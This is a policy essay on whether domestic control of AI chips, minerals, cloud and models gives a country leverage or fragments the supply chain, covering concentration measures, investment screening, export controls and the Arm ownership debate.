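# Domestic control of critical AI technology: does it give a country leverage or fragment the supply chain?

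## The AI supply chain and the ways a state can control part of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots depend on a set of layers called the *AI stack*, which runs from minerals and chipmaking machines through specialised chips and large data centres to the trained models that people use. The minerals, machines and factories needed to make the chips are spread across several continents, and no country holds the whole stack. Many governments now want *domestic control* of the parts they consider critical. Domestic control means the power to decide what a firm or a technology does, through ownership, law, location or contract.

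Supporters of this policy expect it to bring *leverage*, the ability to change what another state or firm does by offering or withholding something it needs. Leverage usually comes from a *chokepoint*, a step in the supply chain with one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute. Critics expect *fragmentation*, in which one shared supply chain splits into separate national or bloc chains that duplicate each other. These chains would cost more and leave each firm with less capital. Others want a country to control a few chokepoints and leave the rest of the supply chain to trade.

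Analysts disagree on what the AI stack includes. Brackett (2026) puts chips, networking, software, computing, data and models at its core in *Supply chain*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Brackett warns that a wider definition dilutes priorities while a narrower one misses risks. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), by ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, adds applications, regulation and the home market for AI firms. The discussion below focuses mostly on the physical layers, because single suppliers are most common there.

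### From the mine to the model

Minerals are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply of gallium, which some kinds of chip require, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper that measures every layer of the chain. China also produces 87 percent of silicon metal and 79 percent of tungsten. Data centres and the power grid also need copper, cobalt, graphite and rare earths, which are often mined in one country and refined in another. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, mines 73 percent of the world's cobalt, while China refines 79 percent of it.

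Electricity is the next layer, and it is unusual because shortages come from a country's own grid and permitting rather than from a foreign supplier. Data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection. In Ireland, data centres reached 22 percent of national electricity demand in 2024, according to Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their own maximum load.

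Chip production depends on a few firms in several countries. Three firms hold 74 percent of the market for chip design software, and the two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, are American. Five firms supply 90 percent of blank silicon wafers, and the two largest are Japanese. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. About 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips come from factories in Taiwan, chiefly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), though Akimitsu takes that share from research published in 2021, before TSMC's newer plant in Arizona began production.

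An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one part, and TSMC does about 90 percent of that too. The finished product is an accelerator, the chip that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia, a US firm, sells about 86 percent of accelerators but owns no factory that makes them.

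Cloud companies buy accelerators by the hundred thousand and rent out the computing power. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have 63 percent of that market. Models are the top layer of the supply chain. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American organisations released 68. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines.

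### Measuring how few suppliers there are

Researchers in minerals, chips and cloud computing each report concentration in their own units, so it is hard to tell whether gallium is a tighter bottleneck than memory. Akimitsu puts the layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. Take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

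$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A market with one supplier scores 100 squared, or 10,000, on the index, while one with a thousand equal suppliers scores 10. TSMC's 90 percent share of advanced packaging contributes 90 squared, or 8,100. A single rival with the remaining 10 percent would add only 100, so nearly all of the score comes from TSMC. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for packaging. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

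| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 | firms |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 | countries |
| Graphite processing | China, 93% | 8,649 | 1.2 | countries |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | firms |
| Rare-earth processing | China, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | countries |
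| Cobalt refining | China, 79% | 6,241 | 1.6 | countries |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | firms |
| Chip design software | top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 | firms |
| Cloud | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 | firms |
| Use of frontier models | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | firms |

These values are as of July 2026, though many of the underlying market shares are for 2024 or 2025. Akimitsu compiled them from public sources (the US Geological Survey for mineral production, industry bodies for refining, market trackers for chips and cloud) and graded each by how directly it had been observed. Where a source groups small suppliers together, the paper omits their squared shares from the sum, so the scores tend to be too low.

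Akimitsu concludes from the table that concentration rises from competition at the top of the stack to near-monopoly at the bottom. Some of the scores are less precise than they look. The packaging, graphite, rare-earth and cobalt scores are each only the square of the leader's share, so each depends on a single estimate. The score for models is based on one day of traffic, 20 July 2026, on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many different models. That traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT on OpenAI's own site, so the real market may well be more concentrated than the score of 1,150 indicates.

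A bigger problem for anyone interested in states is that the index counts firms at the top of the stack and countries at the bottom, as the last column shows. Counted by firm, the developers of frontier models scored around 490 in 2025. Counted by country, the same layer rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, a partial year with only 23 models, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. In memory, an index of 4,174 with a leader at 57 percent implies that the other two firms have a little over a fifth each, and combining the two Korean firms raises the score to roughly 6,600. The gradient is therefore much flatter when counted by country, and the upper layers look much less like an open market to a government that has no model developer or memory maker of its own.

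The index measures only concentration. Akimitsu adds that a large share does not necessarily bring power over price where rivals can enter easily or where the buyer is powerful.

### Why a cut-off matters more than a price rise

For most of the lower stack, a monopoly can do more harm by withholding an input than by overcharging for it, because the input makes up so little of the product's cost. Let *θ* be that share, calculated as the input's price times the quantity used, divided by the product's total cost. When the input's price rises by 1 percent, the cost of the product rises by *θ* times 1 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accelerator costs $10,000 to make and contains $2 of gallium. A tenfold rise in the price of gallium adds only $18 to the cost, which nobody downstream would notice. Without the gallium, the accelerator cannot be made, whatever the buyer offers to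 pay.

China has already used this position. Akimitsu recounts that in 2023 it began requiring a licence for all exports of gallium and germanium, and a year later it banned sales of both metals to American buyers. Gallium then became much more expensive everywhere except in China. By the arithmetic above, the higher price should have had little effect on chipmakers, but being refused a licence would be more serious.

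Electricity is a partial exception to the rule, because it is the largest single operating cost of running a model and its price does affect the total. "No accelerator at all" is also the extreme case, since users can often make do with less of a scarce input. Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate that makers of certain magnets would use about 43 percent less heavy rare earth material in them if the price doubled. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 percent of the electric-vehicle market in 2020 to more than 55 percent in 2025. Rare-earth magnets themselves are harder to replace, because the ferrite alternative has roughly a tenth of their strength. Two minerals with similar HHI scores can therefore expose a buyer to quite different losses, and a government that ranked its vulnerabilities by HHI alone would misrank some of them.

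Few of the mineral chokepoints exist because of geology. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves and 32 percent of its graphite reserves, yet refines most of both. Gallium occurs in nearly all bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and plants recover it as a by-product. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced it until cheaper Chinese material appeared. Other countries could in principle rebuild the capacity, but a new mine takes a decade or more to go from discovery to first output, and an incumbent can cut its prices until a new private refiner fails.

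### Five things that control can mean

For an individual firm, "control" covers at least five separate facts: who owns the shares, where they trade, where the headquarters and staff are, whose law binds the technology, and who runs production.

Larkfell is an invented chip designer. A fund in Abu Dhabi owns 80 percent of it, and the other 20 percent trades on the stock exchange in Amsterdam. The directors and most of the engineers work in Bristol. The engineers use American design software, so United States export rules apply to Larkfell's most advanced chips. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes them.

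The fund in Abu Dhabi can appoint the board, sell the company or close the Bristol office, but it cannot sell chips to a Chinese customer if Washington refuses a licence. Washington can refuse without having a share or an employee in the firm. The production lines are in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a blockade there would stop Larkfell's output whatever its owners decided. Britain taxes the firm and can review a sale. The firm also employs people there, but engineers can resign and move. The Netherlands, where the firm is listed, has the least control. Its stock exchange and regulator can require accounts and disclosures and can suspend trading, but they have almost no say over what the firm designs or whom it supplies. British law also gives little weight to a listing. The UK government's *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions* states that neither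 a UK listing nor having British investors is enough to bring a foreign firm under the Act.

A minister who promised to "keep Larkfell British" would be talking about its offices and staff, since nothing else about the firm is British. Protecting the Bristol office makes sense if the minister fears losing skilled jobs and know-how, but it would do very little to secure British customers' supply of chips in a crisis.

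The fifth kind of control takes a different form with AI models, because "production" continues for as long as anyone uses the product. Whoever runs the servers can change the model or switch it off. ai@cam contrasts a scanner, which a hospital keeps once it has bought it, with a diagnostic system that depends on a foreign provider's updates and data connections and can change without warning. Running an open-weight model on a domestic machine largely removes that risk, though the machine still needs chips from abroad.

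### Investment screening

*Investment screening* is a legal review by which a government can block, condition or reverse the purchase of a firm. Britain does this under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022. Ministers can "call in" a purchase for review when the buyer's holding passes 25, 50 or 75 percent, or when a smaller stake brings material influence over the firm's policy, such as through a right to appoint directors. The Act applies to any buyer, British or foreign. It also covers purchases of foreign firms that are active in the UK or supply goods or services to people there, and of some assets, including intellectual property. In 17 sensitive areas, including AI, the buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance.

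In March 2026, responding to a consultation on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, the UK government announced plans to redraw those areas. Semiconductors would have their own schedule, which would include advanced packaging and chip design, and another schedule would cover 34 critical minerals. The AI schedule would narrow, mostly to firms that create or modify AI systems, and would no longer cover companies that only use them. At that date, ministers had not yet put the legislation before Parliament.

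In practice the British government seldom blocks a purchase. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official figures, gives 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory. According to Bristows, another law firm, officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 (4.4 percent), along with six that nobody had notified. The government can use a final order to impose conditions on a purchase, prohibit it or unwind it (UK government, 2022). Final orders fell from 17 to nine, and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) counts one outright block among the nine. Defence accounted for 58 percent of notifications. These figures don't show how many buyers stayed away because they expected a refusal.

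The American counterpart is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury. It looks only at foreign buyers. A 2018 law extended its remit to some minority stakes in firms with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The president can prohibit a deal on its advice. In China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Commerce run a security review under rules that took effect in January 2021. The review covers foreign investment related to defence, and foreign control of firms in important fields such as information technology.

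All three reviews apply only to transactions, so a government normally cannot use them to intervene in a firm that does not change hands, however badly its owner runs it. It has to use other powers, as the Dutch government did in 2025 when it used an emergency law from 1952 against the chipmaker Nexperia. Britain also cannot review purchases completed before 12 November 2020, such as the 2016 sale of the chip designer Arm to Japan's SoftBank. In a hypothetical case in its guidance, the UK government says it could not demand information from a foreign company in a buyer's supply chain that has no activities in the UK. Screening can stop the wrong buyer from acquiring an existing domestic firm, but it cannot create a second maker of EUV machines, at home or abroad.

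### State shareholdings and golden shares

A government can also own part of a supplier. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel, the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge processors. The stake, which S&P Global values at $8.9 billion, made the government Intel's largest shareholder. With $2.2 billion in earlier grants, total public support came to $11.1 billion.

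The government got few of an owner's usual rights for that money. According to Intel, the stake is passive, with no board seat or special access to information, and the government will vote with the board on most matters. The strongest provision is a warrant, an option to buy a further 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share over five years. The government may use it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel gave up that majority while its shares traded above $20, the government could buy stock below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense. The deal mainly affects who runs production, one of the five kinds of control.

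Intel warned in a filing that the US government's stake weakens other stockholders' voting rights and may limit future deals that would benefit them, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*. It also said that more than 70 percent of its revenue comes from buyers outside the United States, some of whom may view Intel differently with the US government as its largest shareholder.

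The courts are now considering how freely Intel agreed. Most of the money came from grants the company had already won, and court documents show the Commerce Department pressing for shares in return and treating the terms as non-negotiable, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). A shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in federal court in Delaware on 10 April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case over the stake on 10 December. If the documents are accurate, the government had leverage over Intel before it held any shares, because it controlled money that Intel was counting on.

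A *golden share* gives a government more direct control. It is a special share, often worth almost nothing, that lets the government veto specified decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel of Japan, and can use it to veto moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A government can use a golden share to keep offices and plants where they are under a foreign owner, which it cannot do with an ordinary minority stake. Neither instrument affects a firm's suppliers, and Intel still buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

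### Export controls

An *export control* is a rule that requires a government licence before anyone sends a technology to foreigners or gives them access to it. The United States applies such rules to advanced AI chips, the tools that make them and the technicians who service those tools. American rules also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American software or equipment, which is how the United States has some control over Larkfell.

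A licence gives a government more flexibility than a ban because it can attach conditions to sales. In early 2026 the United States approved licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, under conditions intended to balance security against commercial interests. Licensing can also raise revenue. In 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China.

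Brackett concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI effort without crippling it, partly because of smuggling, weak enforcement, Chinese substitutes and the need for allies to adopt matching rules. Open-weight models are another gap, because once a developer has published the parameters, there is no shipment left to license. In 2025, downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, overtook those of American models. Export controls can deny a rival something the country already has, but they do not help the country secure what it lacks.

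### Public purchasing

The last tool is government purchasing. A ministry or health service that promises to buy from domestic AI firms becomes what ai@cam calls an anchor customer, a buyer large and steady enough to help a young firm raise money and prove its product. The group thinks Britain neglects this tool. It argues that the state pays for research and computing power but then buys its AI from established foreign companies, and that British firms that cannot find customers at home sell up or move. As an example, the group cites Tract, a British AI company that closed after two years, whose founders blamed a domestic market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". A founder's account of a failure is not the strongest evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Unlike screening, government purchasing can give a firm a reason to stay before any foreign buyer appears.

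A government can also use its purchasing power as a defence. In another hypothetical case from the UK government's guidance, a suspect buyer wants 70 percent of a foreign company that supplies specialist equipment and services to sensitive British sites. The company has so few links to the UK that ministers decide not to call in the deal. They let it go ahead, stop buying from the company and look for other suppliers. The guidance specifies that other companies could provide those services. A government in the same position with ASML, or with China's gallium refiners, would have no other supplier.

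## The case for keeping AI firms in domestic ownership

Share ownership is only one of the five kinds of control, but it gets most of the political attention, especially when a foreign company tries to buy a well-known firm. Some politicians and technologists think the state should refuse such sales. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI capability is a source of national power.
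2. Whoever owns a firm decides where it invests, whom it serves and when it stops.
3. Foreign owners answer to foreign governments.
4. Once a country has sold a leading firm, it rarely gets it back.
5. The state should therefore block such sales.

Most supporters argue for one or two of these steps and assume the rest. Supporters also differ on which benefits they expect from domestic ownership, and evidence for one benefit is often poor evidence for another.

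### Who holds this view

The British debate keeps returning to Arm, the Cambridge chip designer that SoftBank offered to buy in 2016. In the UK government's *Statement on the proposed takeover of ARM Holdings* (2016), the business secretary, Greg Clark, called the bid "a huge vote of confidence in the British economy". But one of the people who had helped create Arm, writing for the University of Manchester (2016), compared the sale to selling the crown jewels, and added that he had nothing against Japanese business.

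More people objected in 2020, when the American chip company Nvidia tried to buy Arm from SoftBank. Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Arm, called the deal a "disaster for Cambridge, the UK and Europe" and wanted regulators to block it, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Peter Mandelson, a former business secretary, saw a threat to "security of supply and sovereignty", according to City AM's *Lord Mandelson urges UK to block ‘short-sighted’ Arm takeover*. Ed Miliband, then Labour's business spokesman, asked what would happen to the headquarters and the jobs, according to Fortune (2020).

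Peter Kyle, business secretary until July 2026, made a broader case that month to MPs on the Business and Trade Committee. "Imagine that NVIDIA was a UK company," he said (*The work of the Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). Kyle thought such a company would give him more leverage in trade talks and the prime minister more leverage in diplomacy. He also expected it to create a great deal of wealth and many jobs, and to carry British values into its products.

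Kyle lost the business post a few weeks later, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. Burnham merged the technology department into the business department and put Jonathan Reynolds in charge of the enlarged ministry (UK government, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, left the cabinet, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends it, according to Enterprise Nation, a business support network. Narayan had argued in June that sovereignty requires enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices, not ownership of every layer of the stack, Hazell reported from London Tech Week in *UK Sovereign AI* (2026).

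The worry about foreign dependence has outlasted the change of government, but it is unclear whether it will lead to more blocked sales. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Dan Spacie finds no settled answer and describes a Labour government pulled between protecting strategic firms and attracting foreign money. The share of notified deals that officials call in has hardly changed in three years. Reynolds himself has lately stressed access to foreign technology. In December he told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

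### AI as a source of power

In *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*, a magazine report on British AI policy by Martin (2026), Josh Simons says he expects AI and data to be "one of the foundations of power". Simons is a Labour MP and former minister who once worked on AI at Meta. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute told Martin that Britain must build critical technologies "that others depend on".

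A country can have excellent AI firms but little leverage if foreign customers can easily switch to another supplier. By Akimitsu's measure, the use of frontier models is much less concentrated among firms than chipmaking machines or packaging are, so a typical model developer gives its country little bargaining power. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, has gone further and called the British debate on AI sovereignty "slightly dishonest" because of its "marginal relevance".

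Supporters can answer that nobody knows in advance which firm will become hard to replace. Roa Powell of the think tank IPPR told Martin that the government has only a "narrow window" before the concentration of power in AI markets becomes irreversible. If Powell is right, by the time a firm is obviously indispensable, a foreign buyer will be able to see that too. But a government that acts early will also block sales of many firms that never become important, and their founders and investors will bear the cost.

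### What an owner decides

Arm's business is good evidence that it matters who owns a company. Arm licenses chip designs to companies that compete fiercely with one another, so they need to trust it to treat them alike. SoftBank did not compete with these customers and preserved Arm's neutrality, as Fortune (2021) reported. Nvidia was an Arm customer and competed with others. If Nvidia had owned Arm, Arm could have favoured it without any government being involved.

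But that example concerns the owner's business more than its nationality. A British chipmaker that bought Arm would have had the same conflict of interest. The authorities in Washington, Brussels and London that examined Nvidia's bid did so mainly as competition regulators. Nvidia withdrew under their scrutiny, without any minister having to decide that Arm should be British.

The main objection to the second premise is that laws and location constrain a firm regardless of who owns it. According to Fortune, American restrictions on selling chip technology to China already covered some of Arm's inventions while Arm had a Japanese owner. According to RUSI's commentary, British ministers let QDI buy Oxford Nanoscience in 2025 but required it to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying from there. A British buyer under no such order would have been freer to move the factory.

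Supporters of domestic ownership reply that conditions on a foreign takeover cover only what their drafters anticipated. In 2016 Clark spoke of making SoftBank's promises on jobs and the Cambridge headquarters binding. He did not mention where Arm's shares might trade, and SoftBank later listed the company in New York. An order can require a factory to stay open, but it can hardly specify which products the firm should develop in ten years or where it should put its next research group. The owner makes those decisions where the law doesn't cover them, and in a fast-moving industry they may matter more than the existing factory.

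This is probably the best argument for domestic ownership, but it holds only if the owner wants what the government wants, and private British owners may not. Their firms can move abroad without being sold to a foreign buyer. Kyle told MPs that too many British start-ups worth over a billion dollars move to America or elsewhere, drawn by plentiful capital and the regulations there.

### Foreign owners and their governments

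Supporters can point to cases in which American companies stopped serving foreigners because of US government decisions. After the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in 2025, court officials lost access to their email accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after an American order barred foreign nationals from using them. Hazell wrote that "someone else holds the off switch." American cloud companies have assured Britain that they are independent of their government, but Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, doubts that they could resist it.

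These cases are good evidence that foreign suppliers can be a danger, but weaker evidence for the third premise, which is about foreign *owners* of British firms. Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, says the health service, the defence ministry, the police and the courts all rely on cloud services such as Amazon's. These public bodies would still rely on them if Britain had refused every foreign takeover of the past decade. Anthropic's American customers also lost access to the two models, although the company is American.

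A foreign parent company gives its government a second means of control over a British firm, besides export rules. Export rules apply only to specified technology, but a parent under pressure at home can tell its British subsidiary to drop a customer or close a product for any reason. Supporters of domestic ownership might also argue that British firms would have grown into alternatives if foreigners had not bought them. That is possible, but it is a claim about how firms grow, and a switched-off email account is not evidence for it.

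How much this matters depends on the foreign government. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Arm wrestle* (2021) asks whether it made sense to stop Nvidia's bid when the sale would only have moved Arm from a Japanese owner to an American one. The third premise gives some reason to stop it, since the United States had already shown that it would use chip technology against a rival. However, British officials do not treat nationality as decisive. In 2025–26, 52 percent of the deals they called in involved a buyer associated with the UK, against 30 percent for China and 23 percent for the United States. (The shares add up to more than 100 because one deal can have buyers from several countries.) These figures show that officials see risks in British buyers too, though they do not measure how likely a particular buyer is to face a review.

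### Getting a firm back

Simple arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Arm was worth around $370 billion in June 2026, according to *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes in Britain's next tech giants* (Koopman, 2026), or roughly £278 billion at the article's exchange rate. The British government's new Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million, which would buy less than 0.2% of Arm. Ministers also cannot use the National Security and Investment Act to reopen Arm's 2016 sale, which happened too early for the Act to cover.

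But a country that cannot recover a firm may still be able to replace it. LabourList's *Why Labour must expand takeover powers to protect UK jobs and industry* (2026), which favours stronger powers, ranks Britain third in the world both for start-ups and for young companies worth more than a billion dollars. People who sell a firm can put the money and experience into another. However, new firms do not inherit the old one's position. Arm's customers have built their products around its designs, and a Cambridge start-up would need many years to become as hard to leave, if it ever did.

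Arm's present value of $370 billion is also a poor measure of what Britain lost. Arm reached that value under SoftBank and with a New York listing, and nobody knows whether a British-owned Arm would have raised as much capital or made the same choices.

### From the premises to a veto

Someone could accept all four premises and still not want the state to block sales. A veto stops one sale, but it does not give the firm money to grow or customers at home, and it leaves the firm in the hands of an owner who wanted to sell.

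In 2018 the Trump administration stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. This shows that a large market economy can refuse such a takeover, but not that the refusal made the United States better off. Britain had much less precedent for a refusal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote at the time of Nvidia's bid for Arm that the UK government had never blocked a deal on public interest grounds. Vetoing SoftBank's purchase of Arm in 2016 would therefore have been a first, and the government would have needed a legal ground, such as national security, for blocking a buyer from a friendly country.

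Kyle's policies in office went well beyond takeovers. He told MPs that the state-owned British Business Bank would buy more shares in growing companies and accept more risk. He also wanted that investment to give firms a faster route to government contracts. His main example was Wayve, a British self-driving car company valued at £11 billion, which he said "could easily go abroad". Wayve wanted permission to test its cars in London, which a veto over foreign buyers would not have secured. Officials had been slow to take responsibility for allowing the tests until Kyle's department agreed to bear the risk.

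### Three benefits that need different evidence

Kyle's picture of a British Nvidia combines several benefits, including three that are economic or strategic: bargaining power over other countries, protection from being cut off, and a larger share of profits and tax. The invented chip designer Larkfell helps to separate them. Suppose a British pension fund buys the Abu Dhabi fund's 80 percent stake in Larkfell, and nothing else changes.

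*Bargaining power* depends on whether other countries need Larkfell's chips, have no quick substitute, and believe that the British government could stop the supply. The purchase changes none of these conditions. Customers have the same alternatives as before, and the pension fund has a duty to serve its pensioners rather than the government's foreign policy. To withhold the chips, the government would still need an export control, which it could have applied under the old owner. The US government could likewise restrict sales of Nvidia's chips even if most of the company's shareholders lived abroad. Kyle also told MPs that a European trillion-dollar company would very likely come from several countries working together. In that case, Britain would need its partners' agreement before using the company as leverage.

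*Protection from being cut off* depends on whether British users need what the firm makes, and whether it can keep making it without foreign help. British ownership would leave Larkfell just as dependent on its Taiwanese manufacturer and American software. Ownership would matter more for a firm such as Cosine, a British company that is training a coding model for banks and defence contractors on domestic computers, because a foreign buyer could cut off access to that model. Even then, the protection would be partial. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, contains 5,400 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Britain would keep those chips under a foreign export ban, but the ban could stop it from buying more for its next machine.

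A state can have either bargaining power or secure supply without the other. The Netherlands has a strong bargaining position because of ASML, yet a Dutch hospital could still lose an American cloud service. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who studies economic coercion, told Martin that smaller powers should both build up alternative sources of supply and find some "counter leverage". Neither requires the state to keep every leading firm in domestic ownership.

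Ownership matters most directly for profits and tax, though less than it first appears. Suppose a British pension fund, rather than an Abu Dhabi investor, owns 80 percent of Larkfell. The firm makes a profit of £100 million in Britain and pays tax at 25 percent. The Treasury receives £25 million whoever owns the shares. Of the remaining £75 million, £60 million belongs to British pensioners. But the fund had to pay for the stake, and could have invested the money elsewhere. The country comes out ahead only if Larkfell turns out to be worth more than the fund paid.

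Keeping a firm is sometimes very profitable. By June 2026, Arm was worth more than eight times the roughly $40 billion Nvidia offered for it in 2020. A British owner who held on would have made a large profit, but so would a British pension fund that bought Nvidia or Arm shares on the stock market. Tax revenue could also fall after a foreign sale if the new owner moved research or patents abroad, so this argument also depends on what owners decide where the law sets no requirement.

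British law already treats this last benefit differently from the others. Officials can intervene on national security grounds to prevent dependence in critical infrastructure or the loss of an important supply, but not to raise tax receipts. *National Security* (2018), the UK government paper that set out plans for the present Act, states, "National security is not the same as the national interest." Outside national security, LabourList notes, the competition authority can block a takeover only for reducing competition, and ministers can step in on only a few other grounds, such as media plurality. Parliament would have to change the law before ministers could refuse takeovers to keep profits at home.

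The benefits can also conflict. Arm earns money from rival companies in many countries because they trust it to supply them all. If a British government used Arm to put pressure on another state, customers there would have the same reason to worry as when Nvidia tried to buy Arm, and some would start looking for a different design.

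## The case for open ownership and a shared supply chain

Advocates of openness think much of the AI stack depends on trust like that between Arm and its customers. They want firms to be free to have foreign owners and to buy, build and sell wherever they do best. They argue that one shared supply chain makes better technology for less money than several national ones could, and that a government hurts its own firms first when it breaks up that chain.

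### Why one chain might beat several

A chipmaker has to spend heavily before it sells anything. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives a budget of $60–64 billion for plants and equipment in 2026. C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said on the call that a new generation of chips now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to mass production. Much of that development cost is the same however many countries the company sells to, so a firm that can sell only at home has to recover far more from each customer. Marciniak makes a similar point about AI models, whose developers pay for training before they know what the model is worth.

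Chipmakers also improve with practice, which economists call *learning by doing*. As a plant processes more wafers, its engineers track down the causes of defects and the cost of each good chip falls. If two countries each insist on their own plant, the engineers at each one get less practice.

Foreign owners can also bring capital. TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona, which TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) describes as the largest foreign direct investment in American history. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reports that Wei announced another $100 billion on 4 December 2026, though the company's formal statements still gave the lower total.

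Countries also tend to respond to restrictions with their own. The United States limits the chips that China can buy, China limits the gallium that Americans can buy, and each now spends money on substitutes for things the other makes well. Losing foreign know-how may do more harm than losing foreign goods. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) reviewed the industry's history and found that no country outside the United States had developed a semiconductor industry without substantial foreign technology.

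The United States does not fit this last argument well, since it restricts chip exports and owns part of Intel, yet still attracted TSMC's investment. But Wei said the investment was driven by demand from customers based there. A small country would have less to offer investors who disliked its policies.

### Who makes the case

Pinelopi Goldberg, a Yale economist, holds a moderate version of this view. Goldberg (2024) argued that government support alone cannot guarantee success in chipmaking, because so much of the knowledge comes from abroad. She used this argument to explain why industrial policy had worked in Taiwan and South Korea but not in China. She does not oppose subsidies but doubts they can replace foreign partners.

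The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study how the internet is run, goes further and objects to the idea that AI is a race whose winner will hold supreme power. It draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain most by using a new technology across their economy, not by inventing it first. If Ding is right, cheap access to good AI matters more to most countries than owning the firms that make it.

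Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a commercial version of the argument. According to the Project, he thinks chip controls are futile because China can use its other strengths to assemble the computing power it needs. He also thinks the controls cost American firms sales that pay for the research and engineers keeping them ahead. He called the controls the product of a "loser" mentality and the comparison of chips to nuclear bombs "lousy".

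Nvidia makes money on every chip it is allowed to sell, and the Project, which largely agrees with Huang, acknowledges that the argument suits the company. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Nvidia has little reason to give full weight to any military risk from selling to China, because it would keep the profit while others bore the risk. The other side has commercial interests too. According to a Reuters report that the Project cites, the memory maker Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to join American restrictions on chipmaking technology.

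The Project relies mainly on an estimate by Federal Reserve economists of how export controls since 2010 have affected share prices. Affected American firms lost about $1 billion of market value each, or $158 billion in total, compared with $18 billion for the Chinese firms the controls targeted. The American firms' revenue also fell by 8.9 percent on average. These large losses support Huang's claim that controls hurt the seller. But share prices don't measure the harm to unlisted Chinese firms, or a delay to a Chinese weapons programme, which is the kind of effect the controls' supporters want.

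### What a full set of regional chains would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency in chips comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body for American chip companies, and the Boston Consulting Group. It describes a world in which every major region has its own complete chip supply chain, large enough to meet the region's 2019 demand. MUFG's *The staggering cost of semiconductor self sufficiency* (2022) explains that the low and high estimates differ in how many local companies each region would need at each step.

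Building these chains would have cost between $900 billion and $1.2 trillion upfront, plus $45–125 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry study details semiconductor industry globalization problem*. The top of the annual range nearly equals the industry's 2019 profit of $126 billion. SIA and BCG expected chip prices to rise by 35 to 65 percent.

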